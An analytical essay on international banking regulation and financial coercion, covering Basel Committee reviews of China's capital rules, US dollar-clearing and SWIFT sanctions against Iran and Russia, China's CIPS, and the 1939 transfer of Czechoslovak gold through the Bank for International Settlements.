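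In December 2014 the committee published its grades for the final American and European versions of the same rules. It rated the United States largely compliant and the European Union materially non-compliant, the second-lowest grade. The EU received that grade partly because its lawmakers had exempted many derivatives contracts, including those with ordinary companies, from a new capital charge. In the United States, Congress had told regulators to stop relying on credit ratings, which the Basel rules for bundled loans used heavily.

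China did not necessarily have the best-regulated banks of the three. Chinese banks had simpler businesses, so there was less to regulate. Trading risks made up under 1 percent of their risk-weighted assets, and the CBRC had not made some of the more sophisticated Basel methods available. It also had not yet approved any bank to calculate its capital requirements with its own risk models, but the Basel Committee team still graded China's rules for those models compliant.

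China kept its record in later reviews. The committee graded its liquidity rules compliant in 2017 and its stable funding rules, which limit how far banks can rely on money that may leave quickly, compliant in 2019. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2019) gave the top grade to China's limits on large exposures, which cap how much a bank can have at stake with one borrower or connected group. This last result came out in November 2019, well into the trade war between the United States and China. The reviews continued despite the tariff dispute, as both functionalists and Drezner would have predicted.

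### What the grades leave out

An RCAP team grades the text of a country's rules and does not examine how its supervisors apply them. In 2013 the Basel Committee said that its review of China covered neither the soundness of the country's banks nor the effectiveness of the CBRC. The team also did not check how Chinese banks classified their loans or calculated their ratios.

The bank in the example shows how large that gap is. Suppose $4 billion of its company loans will never be repaid and it has set nothing aside for them. If it admits the loss, its capital falls from $10 billion to $6 billion and its risk-weighted assets from $90 billion to $86 billion. Its ratio drops from 11.1 to 7 percent, below the 8 percent minimum for total capital. If it treats the borrowers as sound, it still reports 11.1 percent. The country's rules and its grade are the same in both cases.

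Walter calls it mock compliance when a government adopts an international standard and then lets banks escape it in practice. He expects it where the law is weak, supervisors lack capacity, ownership is concentrated and real compliance would be expensive. He finds it was extensive during China's first decade with the Basel standards. Local governments pressed banks to finance their projects and often did not repay, while lax accounting hid the damage.

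It is harder to say whether mock compliance continued after 2009. China's banks reported that only 0.95 percent of their loans were non-performing at the end of 2012, after an enormous lending boom. An American regulator told Knaack that everyone he knew of viewed Chinese data with a great deal of scepticism. Knaack rejects the charge, arguing that peer review has left less room for mock compliance and that Chinese accounting standards have moved close to international ones. The accounting argument has some weight, but the peer-review argument has much less because the reviewers did not look at the disputed practices.

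In May 2019, Chinese regulators took over Baoshang Bank, a lender in Inner Mongolia that had channelled huge sums to its controlling shareholder. Six months later, China received the Basel Committee's top grade for its rules on large exposures. A bank can evade a good rule, and because the grade covered only the rules, nobody could have used it to detect the problem at Baoshang.

### Why China went further than it had to

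China set stricter capital requirements than Basel III did. It required common equity of 7.5 percent of risk-weighted assets and capital of at least 4 percent of total assets without risk weighting, compared with Basel III minimums of 7 and 3 percent. A country that adopted the rules only to avoid trouble would not have exceeded the minimums, so scholars have looked for reasons inside China as well as abroad.

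Part of the answer is that Chinese banks could meet the rules at little cost. The state had recapitalized them before the crisis, and they had raised more money on the stock market. The government also fixed interest rates to guarantee them a comfortable margin between what they paid depositors and what they charged borrowers. Knaack puts this margin at 2 to 2.5 percentage points after 2009, compared with about 1.45 elsewhere. Chinese banks met all the Basel III capital requirements by September 2012, while Western banks were pressing to have until the end of 2018.

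Low cost explains why nobody in China fought the rules very hard, but not why some wanted them to be stricter. Knaack attributes this mainly to reputation. China's banks had needed rescuing in 1998 and 2003, and the state both owned and supervised the largest of them, so foreign regulators and investors were unlikely to trust China's own assurance that its banks were sound. Meeting a strict version of an international standard was more convincing. The banks wanted that credibility to expand abroad, and the regulators wanted it to gain influence in Basel.

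Knaack's best example is the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC). In 2011 the Federal Reserve blocked ICBC's bid for the American branches of a Hong Kong bank because of concerns about regulation, but in 2012 it allowed the purchase. Knaack links the reversal to China's new capital rules, but the Federal Reserve announced its approval on 9 May, and China did not issue the rules until June. American law also made the decision depend on whether Chinese authorities properly supervised the whole bank, which is a different matter from the text of a capital rule. China had already announced plans for stricter standards in 2011, so the plans may have helped, but they cannot have been the whole reason for the approval.

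Knaack's interviews with 12 financial regulators in China, Hong Kong, the United States and the European Union provide better support for the reputation explanation. A Chinese regulator told him that the motive for the stricter rules was international, and that foreign colleagues had noticed the progress. A Hong Kong regulator thought Beijing wanted to be taken more seriously than other developing countries. These people were close to the decisions, although officials have reason to prefer this explanation to one about factional struggle at home.

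Knaack's other explanation is the struggle between officials who cared most about local growth and those who cared most about financial stability. In 2008 Beijing answered the crisis with a stimulus of 4 trillion yuan (about $586 billion) and pushed most of it through the banks, whose lending grew by a third in 2009. This pleased the first group, but the second had spent a decade trying to stop this sort of lending. Stricter capital rules gave them a way to restrain it, because a bank that must hold more capital against each loan can make fewer loans. An international commitment, with foreign reviewers checking on it, was also harder for their opponents to undo. Japanese regulators had used the 1988 accord in much the same way.

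Walter likewise thinks domestic worries mattered most, but adds a motive involving the United States. Chinese officials had concluded from the crisis that poor regulation in rich countries was a serious danger to China. The United States had been slow to apply Basel II and might delay again. If China hesitated, Americans could use that as an excuse, as they had with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. In Walter's view, China complied partly to keep the United States following the rules. This is close to what functionalists describe, since each side was exposed to the other's mistakes.

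China's next decision supports the domestic explanation. It had planned to apply the new capital requirements years ahead of the international timetable, but when economic growth slowed, it postponed the deadline to the end of 2018. Chinese banks still wanted to expand abroad just as much, so the value of a good reputation had probably not fallen, but the pressure for credit at home had grown. Reputation seems to have made strict rules more attractive to China without making it willing to give up much for them.

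Chinese leaders could act on any of these motives without trusting the United States, and American officials did not have to make China comply. Both sides could treat the rules as technical because China's government wanted roughly what the committee asked for and could do it without giving up much.

### Who has adopted the final rules in 2026

The committee finished Basel III in 2017 with revisions that include limits on how far banks can cut their capital requirements by using their own risk models. Members were supposed to apply the revisions from 2022, but the committee postponed the date to 2023 because of the pandemic. China began applying them on 1 January 2024. The European Union followed a year later, but without the part on trading risk. In 2025 the European Commission postponed that part for a second time, to January 2027.

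The United States has still not adopted the revisions. In 2023 its regulators proposed a version that they estimated would raise affected banks' capital requirements by about 16 percent. The law firm Debevoise (2026) describes a "significant backlash", and the agencies reconsidered. They issued a new proposal on 19 March 2026, after what Freshfields' *Basel III Endgame, Take Two* (2026) calls nearly three years of controversy. On 1 December, EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reported that the Federal Reserve was preparing to finalize its rules.

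Unlike the old version, which would have raised capital requirements, the new one would lower them by 2.4 percent for the largest American banks, according to Roundtable Weekly's *Federal Regulators Release Revised Basel III Endgame Proposal* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements* finds that the proposal and other recent rules would together cut required Tier 1 capital, the kind that best absorbs losses, by 5.6 to 7.9 percent, depending on the type of bank.

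American banks and industries that depend on their loans opposed the 2023 proposal, and rivalry with China explains very little of the dispute. *Roundtable Weekly*, which reported the lower weights for mortgages, is the newsletter of a real-estate lobby. Lenders and builders were arguing over who would pay, which is an ordinary way for a capital rule to become political. The proposal stalled for three years without anyone having to present it as a threat to national survival.

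Competition with the United States did play a part in Europe. The Commission justified its delays by citing uncertainty about American rules, since European trading desks would otherwise face stricter ones than the New York banks they compete with. The sharpest quarrel over relative gains in bank capital has therefore been between allies, whose banks compete for the same customers. Grieco's theory allows for that, but the quarrel is commercial and could not be predicted from military rivalry.

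The Basel Committee cannot force the United States to meet its standard. If the final US rules fall short, reviewers can give the country a poor grade but cannot penalize it further. The European Union has had a poor grade since 2014.

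## How dollar clearing and SWIFT are used for coercion

Violating American sanctions carries much heavier penalties than a poor grade from the Basel Committee. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to moving dollars for Sudanese, Cuban and Iranian clients and agreed to pay almost $9 billion. The United States could prosecute a French bank because the payments had passed through New York.

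The power to coerce came from dollar clearing, which means settling payments in US dollars, usually through accounts at banks subject to US law. Finance was never separate from security politics. The United States has used payments against its adversaries for decades, and against Iran under a declared national emergency since 1995.

### One payment, step by step

Suppose that early in 2008 a refiner in South Korea owes an Iranian seller $10 million for oil. The seller keeps a dollar account at a bank in Dubai.

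1. The refiner tells its bank in Seoul to pay, and the bank deducts $10 million from the refiner's account.
2. The Seoul bank has a dollar account of its own at a bank in New York. Bankers call this a correspondent account. The Dubai bank has one too, at a different New York bank.
3. The Seoul bank sends its New York correspondent a message over SWIFT, a network that banks own jointly and run from near Brussels. The message names the payer, the recipient and the banks involved. It carries instructions but no money.
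4. The Seoul bank's correspondent deducts $10 million from the Seoul bank's account. It then pays the Dubai bank's correspondent, either through CHIPS, a private clearing house in New York, or through the accounts that both hold at the Federal Reserve.
5. The Dubai bank's correspondent adds $10 million to the Dubai bank's account. The Dubai bank then credits the Iranian seller.

The payment began abroad, changed balances in New York and ended abroad, so bankers call it a "U-turn". The dollars never left the United States. *Iranian Transactions Regulations* (2008), from the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that runs sanctions, describes the same route.

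US law applies at step 4 because the two correspondents are banks in New York, which may not serve Iran without permission. It applies even though the buyer, the seller and their banks are all foreign and the oil never enters the US. Until 2008, a standing exception let the correspondents process U-turns if the banks at both ends were foreign and not Iranian. OFAC revoked the exception on 10 November 2008, which the U.S. Treasury described as closing the "last general entry point" for Iranian banks.

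A New York bank that sees Iran in the message now has to refuse the payment, so the refiner has a reason to leave Iran out. Hiding Iran's involvement is also illegal, even for a foreign company, because it causes an American bank to break the law. OFAC (2024) applied this rule to SCG Plastics, a Thai company that sold resin from a plant in Iran and gave its origin as the "Middle East". American banks processed 467 related transfers, worth $291 million, in 2017 and 2018. The company settled for $20 million; the maximum penalty was about $600 million. OFAC acknowledged that a foreign company selling foreign goods might break no US rule until an American bank handles the money.

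Companies get into the same trouble over smaller sums. According to the law firm Hunton, a company called TransTel used a dollar account in Singapore to make 104 payments worth just over $11 million, some of them to Iranian suppliers. None of the payment instructions mentioned Iran.

### Primary and secondary sanctions

The sanctions described so far are primary sanctions, which bind Americans and anyone who involves an American bank in a forbidden deal. The refiner could avoid them by paying in euros through European banks, since the payment would not pass through a New York bank.

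Secondary sanctions are meant to close that gap by threatening third parties' access to the American market if they keep dealing with the target, as the Atlantic Council explains. According to OFAC's summary, a law of 31 December 2011 required the president to close or restrict the US correspondent accounts of foreign banks that knowingly handled significant transactions with Iran's central bank. The current regulation, available on the federal eCFR website, covers what a foreign bank does "in any location or currency".

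If the Seoul bank handled the refiner's $10 million payment in euros, it might not break any law that applies to it. But it could lose the New York account it needs for all its dollar business, which is worth far more to the bank than the fee on one payment.

A bank with little dollar business has less to lose from being cut off. Koning (2024), who writes a blog about payments, gives the example of the Bank of Kunlun, a small Chinese bank that kept handling Iranian transactions after the 2011 law. The United States cut it off in 2012, and it stayed in business. When Koning wrote, it was still the only bank on the American list of foreign banks barred from having a US correspondent account.

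### Why payments pass through a few hubs

Nobody designed this system for coercion. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, trace it to choices that banks made to save money.

In the early 1970s, banks sent each other payment instructions by telegram and telex, which were slow and insecure. First National City Bank of New York, now Citibank, built its own system and hoped to sell it to other banks. European banks and its American competitors did not want to depend on a rival, so they founded SWIFT in 1973. They put its headquarters near Brussels to avoid choosing between New York and London. By 2016, SWIFT connected about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried 6.5 billion messages a year.

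Banks wanted a single hub because it requires far fewer connections. Linking 11,000 banks directly to one another would take 11,000 × 10,999 / 2 connections, or about 60 million, while linking each bank to a hub takes 11,000. Each new member also makes the hub more useful to the next one. A competitor has to offer something better and persuade thousands of banks to move at about the same time, so banks tend to keep using the existing hub.

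Farrell and Newman argue that such hubs give power to whichever state controls them. They call it "weaponized interdependence" when a state uses that control to spy on others or cut them off from the network. They were arguing partly against Slaughter, who had described a world of webs with many possible paths, where states gain power by working together. Farrell and Newman think global networks more often route most of their traffic through the center.

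Spying produces what they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate. A state that can read the hub's records learns who is paying whom, including between two foreign countries. Cutting others off produces the chokepoint effect, which works because the target's partners use the same hub and can't easily go around it.

A state can spy through a hub or cut others off from it only if it has legal or physical control over the hub, and laws and agencies able to use that control. The European Union had SWIFT on its territory but no equivalent of OFAC, so it could act only when its members agreed on formal sanctions. The United States met both conditions for spying on internet traffic, much of which passes through American companies. But it had no ready legal means to make those companies cut other countries off, and several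 administrations thought an open internet served American interests anyway. The oil market has too many buyers and sellers to offer a single point of control.

### Reading the messages

In 1992, the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that sets rules against money laundering, asked SWIFT for access to its records. SWIFT refused, arguing that it was like a telephone company and that governments should ask the banks. It kept that position for the rest of the decade.

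After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed SWIFT. SWIFT kept a full copy of its records at a data centre in Virginia, where US law applied, and it complied. The programme stayed secret until American newspapers revealed it in 2006.

The U.S. Treasury's *Terrorist Finance Tracking Program* (2019) credits SWIFT data with thousands of leads and states that officials may search the data only in terrorism cases. The Treasury is judging its own programme, though a European Commission review also found it effective. By early 2010 SWIFT had stopped sending messages between European banks to its American centre, according to Swift's *Terrorist Finance Tracking Program*. But an agreement between the United States and the European Union, in force since 1 August 2010, lets the Treasury request data stored in Europe as well. Farrell and Newman think European governments accepted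 this because the Americans shared what they found.

Governments got SWIFT's records only after the September 11 attacks in 2001, which made American officials willing to compel a company they had previously left alone. The shape of the network can't explain this timing, since SWIFT was already a hub in 1992, but the framing explanation fits it.

### Cutting off Iran in 2012 and 2018

In January 2012 an American campaign group, United Against Nuclear Iran, accused SWIFT of helping Iran pay for a nuclear weapons programme. On 2 February the Senate Banking Committee backed a measure that would have let the US government punish SWIFT. In March the European Union, which had its own worries about the programme, banned messaging services for Iranian banks on its sanctions list, and SWIFT disconnected as many as 30 of them, including the central bank. SWIFT's chief executive called the step extraordinary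 and unprecedented.

SWIFT reconnected most of the disconnected Iranian banks in 2016, after Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work. In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear agreement. The European Union wanted to keep the agreement and opposed a new cut-off, but SWIFT disconnected the main Iranian banks again that November. SWIFT said it did this to protect the stability of the wider financial system.

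The second cut-off, in 2018, does not fit Farrell and Newman's expectation that the United States and its allies could use SWIFT as a chokepoint "so long as they agree", because its headquarters are in Europe. The allies disagreed with Washington that year, and the cut-off still happened. The most likely reason is that the banks that own and govern SWIFT all need accounts in New York. If so, dollar clearing is a stronger chokepoint than SWIFT, though SWIFT is better known. The 2019 article examines SWIFT in detail and mostly leaves dollar clearing to later work.

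In 2019 France, Germany and Britain, three of Europe's largest economies, tried to get around dollar clearing and SWIFT by setting up a company to handle trade with Iran without using dollars. They could not get their own banks and companies to use it, and it completed only one transaction before its owners closed it in 2023. *What are Secondary Sanctions?*, an explainer from The Dispatch, attributes the failure to American threats, while the owners blamed Iranian obstruction.

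### The BNP Paribas penalty

The BNP Paribas case best illustrates why banks take these threats seriously. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas Sentenced for Conspiring to Violate the International Emergency Economic Powers*, the bank knowingly moved more than $8.8 billion through the United States for clients under sanctions between 2004 and 2012. About $6.4 billion was for Sudan, $1.74 billion for Cuba and more than $650 million for business tied to Iran. Some of the Iranian business continued for nearly two years after the bank began an internal investigation and promised to cooperate.

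The bank pleaded guilty in July 2014. In May 2015 a judge in New York ordered it to forfeit $8.83 billion and pay a $140 million fine, together the largest financial penalty in any criminal case up to then. New York's state regulator suspended the bank's dollar clearing for a year in the business lines most involved, and 13 employees, including the group chief operating officer, left the bank.

BNP Paribas survived a $9 billion penalty, but a complete loss of dollar clearing would be much harder for a large bank to survive. Regulators also suspended part of BNP Paribas's dollar clearing, which reminded other banks that a full suspension was possible. European banks therefore had good reason to turn away Iranian customers, even when their own governments wanted the business.

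### Russia's banks and reserves from 2022

Western governments threatened to cut Russia off from SWIFT after it annexed Crimea in 2014. The head of VTB, a large state-owned bank, replied that such a step would bring the countries to the verge of war. President Putin predicted that sanctions would drive other countries away from the dollar, and said his American friends were sawing off the branch they sat on.

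On 26 February 2022, two days after Russia launched its full invasion of Ukraine, the United States, the European Union and several allies announced that they would disconnect selected Russian banks from SWIFT and block Russia's central bank from using its reserves. SWIFT cut off seven banks on 12 March. The list left out Sberbank, the country's largest bank, and Gazprombank, because European buyers used them to pay for Russian gas and oil. The European Union added Sberbank in June. The exceptions are evidence of how much the countries imposing the sanctions also depended on the network.

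Freezing the reserves was the more drastic measure. A central bank holds reserves as foreign bonds and deposits, which are recorded on the books of institutions in other countries. The allies froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's approximately $640 billion in reserves. Most of the frozen money was in Europe, much of it at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks and governments, so Washington could not have frozen it all alone.

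In December 2023 the United States extended secondary sanctions to foreign banks that support Russia's military industry. This was the first use of such sanctions under the recent Russia programme, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *U.S. Authorizes Secondary Sanctions on Banks Supporting Russia’s Military-Industrial Base*. So for almost two years before that, a bank in Turkey or China could handle much of this trade in its own currency without the threat of secondary sanctions, which Iran's partners had faced since 2011.

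### Did the measures work?

Banking measures clearly hurt their targets. The blog post *The first round of U.S. secondary sanctions on Russia is working* points out that Iran's oil exports halved after 2012, jumped when the sanctions ended in 2016 and collapsed again after 2018. The timing is persuasive, but the European Union also stopped buying Iranian oil in 2012, so we cannot tell how much of the first fall came from banking measures.

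It is less clear whether these measures changed what governments did. The best evidence that they did is the 2015 nuclear agreement. Iran's foreign minister, Javad Zarif, said during the talks that the deal depended on the lifting of sanctions, and Iran had made access to SWIFT a priority. When the same measures returned in 2018 without European support, Iran responded by enriching more uranium. By June 2026, PYMNTS reported in *Banks Face Compliance-Related Headaches From Iran Deal* (2026), the White House was trying to undo decades of sanctions to halt a war with Iran. By late August, the White House was threatening new sanctions.

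Russia's economy shrank by little more than 1 percent in 2022 and grew the following year, helped by high energy prices and war spending. The loss of reserves seriously harmed the Russian state but did not stop its army from fighting.

Research on sanctions in general is not encouraging either. The best-known count, by Gary Hufbauer and his colleagues, found at least partial success in about a third of some 200 cases. Robert Pape reviewed an earlier version of their list and accepted only 5 of its 40 successes. He rejected the others because the target had yielded to force or never conceded, or because the case did not clearly belong on the list. Most of those cases involved trade and came before the United States learned to use payments this way. In 2019, US government auditors found that agencies could describe the economic damage their sanctions did but had trouble showing that the sanctions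 achieved policy goals.

On this evidence, payment sanctions reliably impose costs, but they produce concessions mainly when allies join in and the target believes that complying will end the sanctions. This conclusion relies heavily on one agreement with one country.

### How the targets adapted

Iran has responded mainly by hiding its continued use of the dollar. *How Billions in Iranian Money Passes Through U.S. Banks* (Jones and Tokar, 2026) reports that billions of dollars a year still reach American correspondent accounts through front companies and foreign banks. On 28 August 2026 the Treasury moved to cut off the Emirati branch of Banque Misr, an Egyptian state bank. The branch had routed up to $1.8 billion for companies that may have belonged to Iranian networks. In November the Treasury's financial-crime unit flagged $14.7 billion in suspect transactions, as reported in *Nearly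 $15 billion in possible Iranian 'shadow banking' flagged by US Treasury* (Hilotin, 2026).

These sums suggest that Washington does not control every dollar payment, since a New York bank can refuse only the payments it recognizes as prohibited. They also suggest that the dollar is still very useful, since Iranian traders risk seizure to pay suppliers who want dollars.

China has built an alternative, the Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS), which opened in 2015 and settles payments in yuan, much as CHIPS does in dollars. CIPS can also carry messages, but many of its users have continued to send theirs over SWIFT. At the end of August 2026, it had 211 direct and 1,642 indirect participants, and about 5,300 banks in 192 countries and regions used it, according to People's Daily Online's *الصين توسع شبكة المدفوعات عبر الحدود بشكل متزايد* (2026).

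CIPS is growing quickly. It handled 182.8 trillion yuan (about $27.4 trillion) in the first ten months of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to a Bloomberg calculation in 凤凰网's *CIPS前10个月交易182.8万亿元创新高，人民币国际化转向投资驱动* (2026). That is roughly $130 billion per working day, compared with about $1.8 trillion a day for CHIPS.

The yuan's share of world payments depends on which payments are counted. SWIFT ranked the yuan fifth in August 2026, with 3.26 percent of payments by value (EconoTimes, *PBOC Governor Says Yuan Ranks Third Under Broader Payment Measure*, 2026), down from a peak of 4.7 percent in July 2024. The governor of the People's Bank of China puts the share at 6 to 7 percent because he also counts payments through CIPS and inside banks (Ding, *Yuan Ranks Third in Global Payments Under Broader Measure, PBOC Chief Says*, 2026). The yuan's falling share on SWIFT and record traffic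 on CIPS suggest that more yuan payments are bypassing SWIFT, and so staying out of the records that the US Treasury can request.

The dollar's position has weakened only slowly. It accounted for about half of SWIFT payments by value in 2025. According to International Monetary Fund data, it made up about 57 percent of central banks' foreign-currency reserves that year, against about 2 percent for the yuan. The dollar's share was about 71 percent in 2000, so most of the decline came before the 2022 freeze of Russia's reserves, and much of the lost share went to smaller currencies such as the Canadian and Australian dollars. These figures leave out gold, which central banks bought at a rate of more than 1,000 tonnes a year from 2022 to 2024. Foreign governments cannot freeze gold that a country holds in its own vaults, so some of the reaction to the 2022 freeze probably took the form of gold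 purchases.

The dollar's correspondent network is still much wider than those of its rivals. Among banks in emerging and developing economies that list their correspondents, 90 percent had one for dollars and 34 percent had one for yuan, according to research summarized by the Becker Friedman Institute. Chains of dollar or euro correspondents could connect four to five times as many cross-border pairs of banks as yuan chains.

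CIPS also does not protect banks from secondary sanctions. If the Korean refiner paid its $10 million in yuan, no American bank would see the payment or be able to stop it, but a large Chinese bank that handled it could still lose its New York account. Routing the payment through a bank like Kunlun, which has no dollar business to lose, would avoid that risk, but such a bank is of little use for ordinary trade with the rest of the world. China can therefore shield a limited amount of business with sanctioned countries today, and could shield much more only if its big banks could do without the dollar.

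### The theory's critics, and what Farrell and Newman changed

Farrell and Newman called their 2019 study a plausibility probe, an early check on whether an idea deserves a full test. Its main gap is that hubs explain what a state can do but not when it will do it. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, Farrell and Newman 2020) collected responses from other scholars, including Michael Mastanduno, who looked to national security for the missing explanation. This seems right. The United States could have served subpoenas on SWIFT in the 1990s and used secondary sanctions against Russia's trading partners in 2022, but in both cases the network was in place years before officials were ready to use it.

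Another contributor, Stacie Goddard, instead asked how interdependence gives leverage to states that want to change the international order. Farrell and Newman had anticipated some of this in *Introducing a New Paper on Weaponized Interdependence*, a 2019 blog post in which they warned that the United States might overreach and that China and Russia were studying economic coercion.

Farrell and Newman's prediction that overuse would weaken the system has held up less well so far. Daniel McDowell's *Bucking the Buck* (2023) found that governments under American sanctions, or afraid of them, do try to move away from the dollar, but usually with modest results. Farrell and Newman thought the real damage would come from America's allies, who are the most able to build a substitute. After the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, European allies set up a company to keep trade with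 Iran going, but it completed only one transaction. In 2022 the allies joined the United States in sanctioning Russia. The prediction is still hard to refute, because erosion could start slowly and then speed up. Users stay with the system because others use it, so each departure gives the rest less reason to stay.

The two have since widened their theory, which in 2019 mostly described a privilege of the United States and Europe. *Underground Empire* (2023) gives more room to the businesses that built the hubs and extends the argument to other networks, including the supply of advanced chips. In a 2025 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, they described an arms race in which the United States had become a target as well. They argued that China had learned to use its hold on rare earths, the metals that go into magnets and motors, and had built the agencies to do it, while Washington was weakening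 its own.

### The committee kept meeting

American officials make sanctions very differently from capital rules. The Basel Committee consults the public on its drafts, but OFAC ended the U-turn exception without inviting comments, because US law exempts foreign affairs from the usual procedure. The change took effect the day it was published. Few areas of financial policy come closer to securitization than sanctions, which involve a named enemy, a declared emergency and an exemption from the ordinary rules.

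Financial coercion and technical cooperation continued at the same time. The United States cut the Bank of Kunlun off from dollar clearing in 2012, and in 2013 the Basel Committee graded China's capital rules compliant. The Committee gave China another top grade in November 2019, a year after Iran's banks lost access to SWIFT for the second time. China opened CIPS between those two reviews to prepare for the possibility that the United States would use the dollar against it. Its officials kept discussing bank capital with the Americans during this time.

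This is partly because different officials are involved. OFAC has no seat in Basel, and the bank supervisors who do have one don't choose whom to sanction. But the separation is far from complete. The Federal Reserve, which sits on the Basel Committee, fined BNP Paribas $508 million for breaking sanctions. Central banks also oversee SWIFT. The Treasury says the overseers it informed about its subpoenas included the Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank and the Bank of Japan. Since 2012, a wider forum on SWIFT's oversight has included the People's Bank of China.

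The subject matter explains more of the cooperation, because a capital rule, unlike control over payments, gives neither side a way to coerce the other. This fits the revised version of realism, but it doesn't explain why neither government used the committee to retaliate. China could have walked out over U.S. sanctions on the Bank of Kunlun or blocked a standard that needed its consent, and the United States could have refused to sit with a country whose bank was helping Iran. Each apparently valued the committee more than making such a protest, at a time when neither was using financial coercion against the other's largest banks.

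## Central-bank bodies under war and sanctions

The Basel Committee meets at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank in Basel that central banks own and use to hold some of their gold and currency. The BIS has faced much harder tests than the dispute over the Bank of Kunlun. In 1939 it obeyed an order to transfer Czechoslovakia's gold to Germany after the German invasion, and in 2022 it shut out Russia's central bank after Russia invaded Ukraine.

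### How Germany got the Czechoslovak gold

Governments founded the BIS in 1930 to handle German reparations for the First World War and to help central banks cooperate. Reparations ended within about two years, so cooperation became its main work. According to the BIS's own history, its board in the 1930s brought together the heads of the main European central banks, including the German Reichsbank and the Bank of England. The founding treaties gave the BIS special immunities that limited what governments could do to the assets it held.

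Czechoslovakia's central bank kept some of its gold with the BIS. The BIS had no vault, so it stored the gold at the Bank of England in the BIS's name. The Bank of England's customer was therefore the BIS, not the Czechoslovak central bank.

The Bank of England's internal history and the documents that Czechoslovakia submitted after the war together show how the gold changed hands. *The Tripartite Commission and the Czechoslovak Monetary Gold* (Michálek, 2017) describes the Czechoslovak documents.

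1. On 15 March 1939 German troops occupied Prague.
2. On 18 March two senior officials of the Czechoslovak central bank, František Peroutka and Josef Malík, signed an order asking the BIS to transfer the gold to the Reichsbank.
3. On 21 March the BIS asked the Bank of England to move about £5.6 million of gold from one numbered BIS account to another. The Bank did so the same day.
4. On 24 March the BIS wrote to Prague that it had carried out the order.
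5. By the end of the month the Reichsbank had disposed of the gold. About £4 million went to the Belgian and Dutch central banks, and the rest was for sale in London.

The transfer covered 1,845 bars weighing about 23 tonnes. Germany became the owner without anyone having to break a rule or remove a bar from the vault.

On 16 March 1939, the MP George Strauss asked the government to keep the Czech gold from the Germans, according to Hansard, the official record of Parliament. The finance minister, Sir John Simon, replied that he had asked the Bank of England not to make exceptional transfers of Czech gold without consulting the government. Parliament also passed a law blocking Czech assets in Britain, which eventually covered £14 million to £15 million. Neither the request nor the law stopped the transfer, because the gold was in the name of the BIS.

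### What the two banks said in their defence

*Obliged to Act* (Evening Post, May 1939) reported that BIS officials said they had been obliged to act because the order bore the correct signature. The BIS now says it later emerged that the Czech officials had signed under duress. Malík confirmed this in a letter to the BIS's president in October 1939, after escaping to Paris. But the BIS had good reason to suspect duress in March, since the officials signed three days after a foreign army entered their city.

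Simon gave Parliament three arguments on 5 June, according to Hansard. He said the Bank of England did not know whose gold it held for the BIS. He said treaties of 1930 and 1936 barred the government from interfering. He also said that the two Bank of England men on the BIS board, including the Bank's governor, Montagu Norman, did "not represent British policy".

The Bank of England's own history contradicts the first argument. The Bank's staff were "fairly sure" that the gold came from a Czech account and believed, with less certainty, that it was going to the Reichsbank. When Simon asked in late May whether the Bank still had the gold, Norman avoided the question by replying that the Bank could not tell the BIS's own gold from its customers'.

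The treaty argument was better, and Robert Boothby, a Conservative MP who disliked the transfer, thought the government was on sound legal ground. But no treaty prevented Norman from objecting inside the BIS. The governor of the Bank of France had proposed a joint protest and a request to hold all Czech assets until the board next met. On 22 March Norman told colleagues that he had refused because it would be wrong and dangerous for the BIS's future if board members tried to influence its president for political reasons. The main transfer had gone through the day before, so a protest might have come too late.

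Another Conservative MP, Brendan Bracken, suggested a response that did not require the BIS to take sides. In the debate of 26 May 1939, recorded in Hansard, he asked what a British banker would do if a gangster presented a cheque from a customer the banker knew to be a captive. Bracken said the banker would ask for more details and call the police, and that a good lawyer could have kept the Reichsbank writing letters for two or three years. This is a convincing reply to the BIS's defence, because checking whether a customer is acting freely is also part of ordinary banking.

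In March 1939 the experts kept politicians out, as insulation is meant to ensure, and Germany benefited. If a bank carries out every correctly signed order, an army can use the bank by forcing someone to sign one.

### What the war changed

Britain abandoned its view of the treaties when it went to war with Germany that September. The Treasury told the Bank of England to consult it before acting on any BIS order and to refuse orders that might help the enemy. Norman complained that this contradicted what the government's lawyers had said months earlier. In October France asked for help stopping the BIS from handing over more Czech gold, held in Amsterdam and Bern. The government was no longer willing to respect Norman's independence, and the Foreign Office agreed to have him join the kind of protest he had refused to make in March.

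The BIS suspended its board meetings until December 1946 and adopted a neutrality code, which its *Introductory note on the Bank for International Settlements, 1930-1945* (1997) reproduces. Under the code, the BIS would not do business for a country's central bank in the market or currency of that country's enemy. It also would not hold one belligerent's gold in another's territory in the BIS's own name.

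These rules protected countries at war from each other, so they would not have stopped the transfer of March 1939. Britain and Germany were still at peace then, and Germany had taken over a country without a war.

The code also left the BIS with a large financial interest in Germany. In the early 1930s it had invested reparations money there, and by September 1939 these investments were worth 294 million gold francs, more than half its assets. The Reichsbank kept paying interest on them throughout the war, mostly in gold. Investigators later found that 3.7 tonnes of the gold the BIS received from the Reichsbank had come from the looted reserves of Belgium and the Netherlands, and that the Germans had melted it down to hide its origin. The BIS returned that amount in 1948.

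### Why the BIS survived Bretton Woods

In July 1944, delegates from the Allied countries met at Bretton Woods to plan the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. They recommended closing the BIS "at the earliest possible moment". According to a secret American staff paper, the National Advisory Council's *Bank for International Settlements*, they did so because they expected the BIS to compete with the new institutions and because some of them thought it had collaborated with the Germans.

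Three successive US Treasury secretaries pressed Britain to carry out the recommendation, with results the paper called "practically nil". European central bankers lobbied to keep the BIS, and European governments had it settle payments among them. The Fund and the World Bank no longer saw the BIS as a competitor. The paper advised Washington to let the matter drop, and described the charge of collaboration as contentious and not necessarily important.

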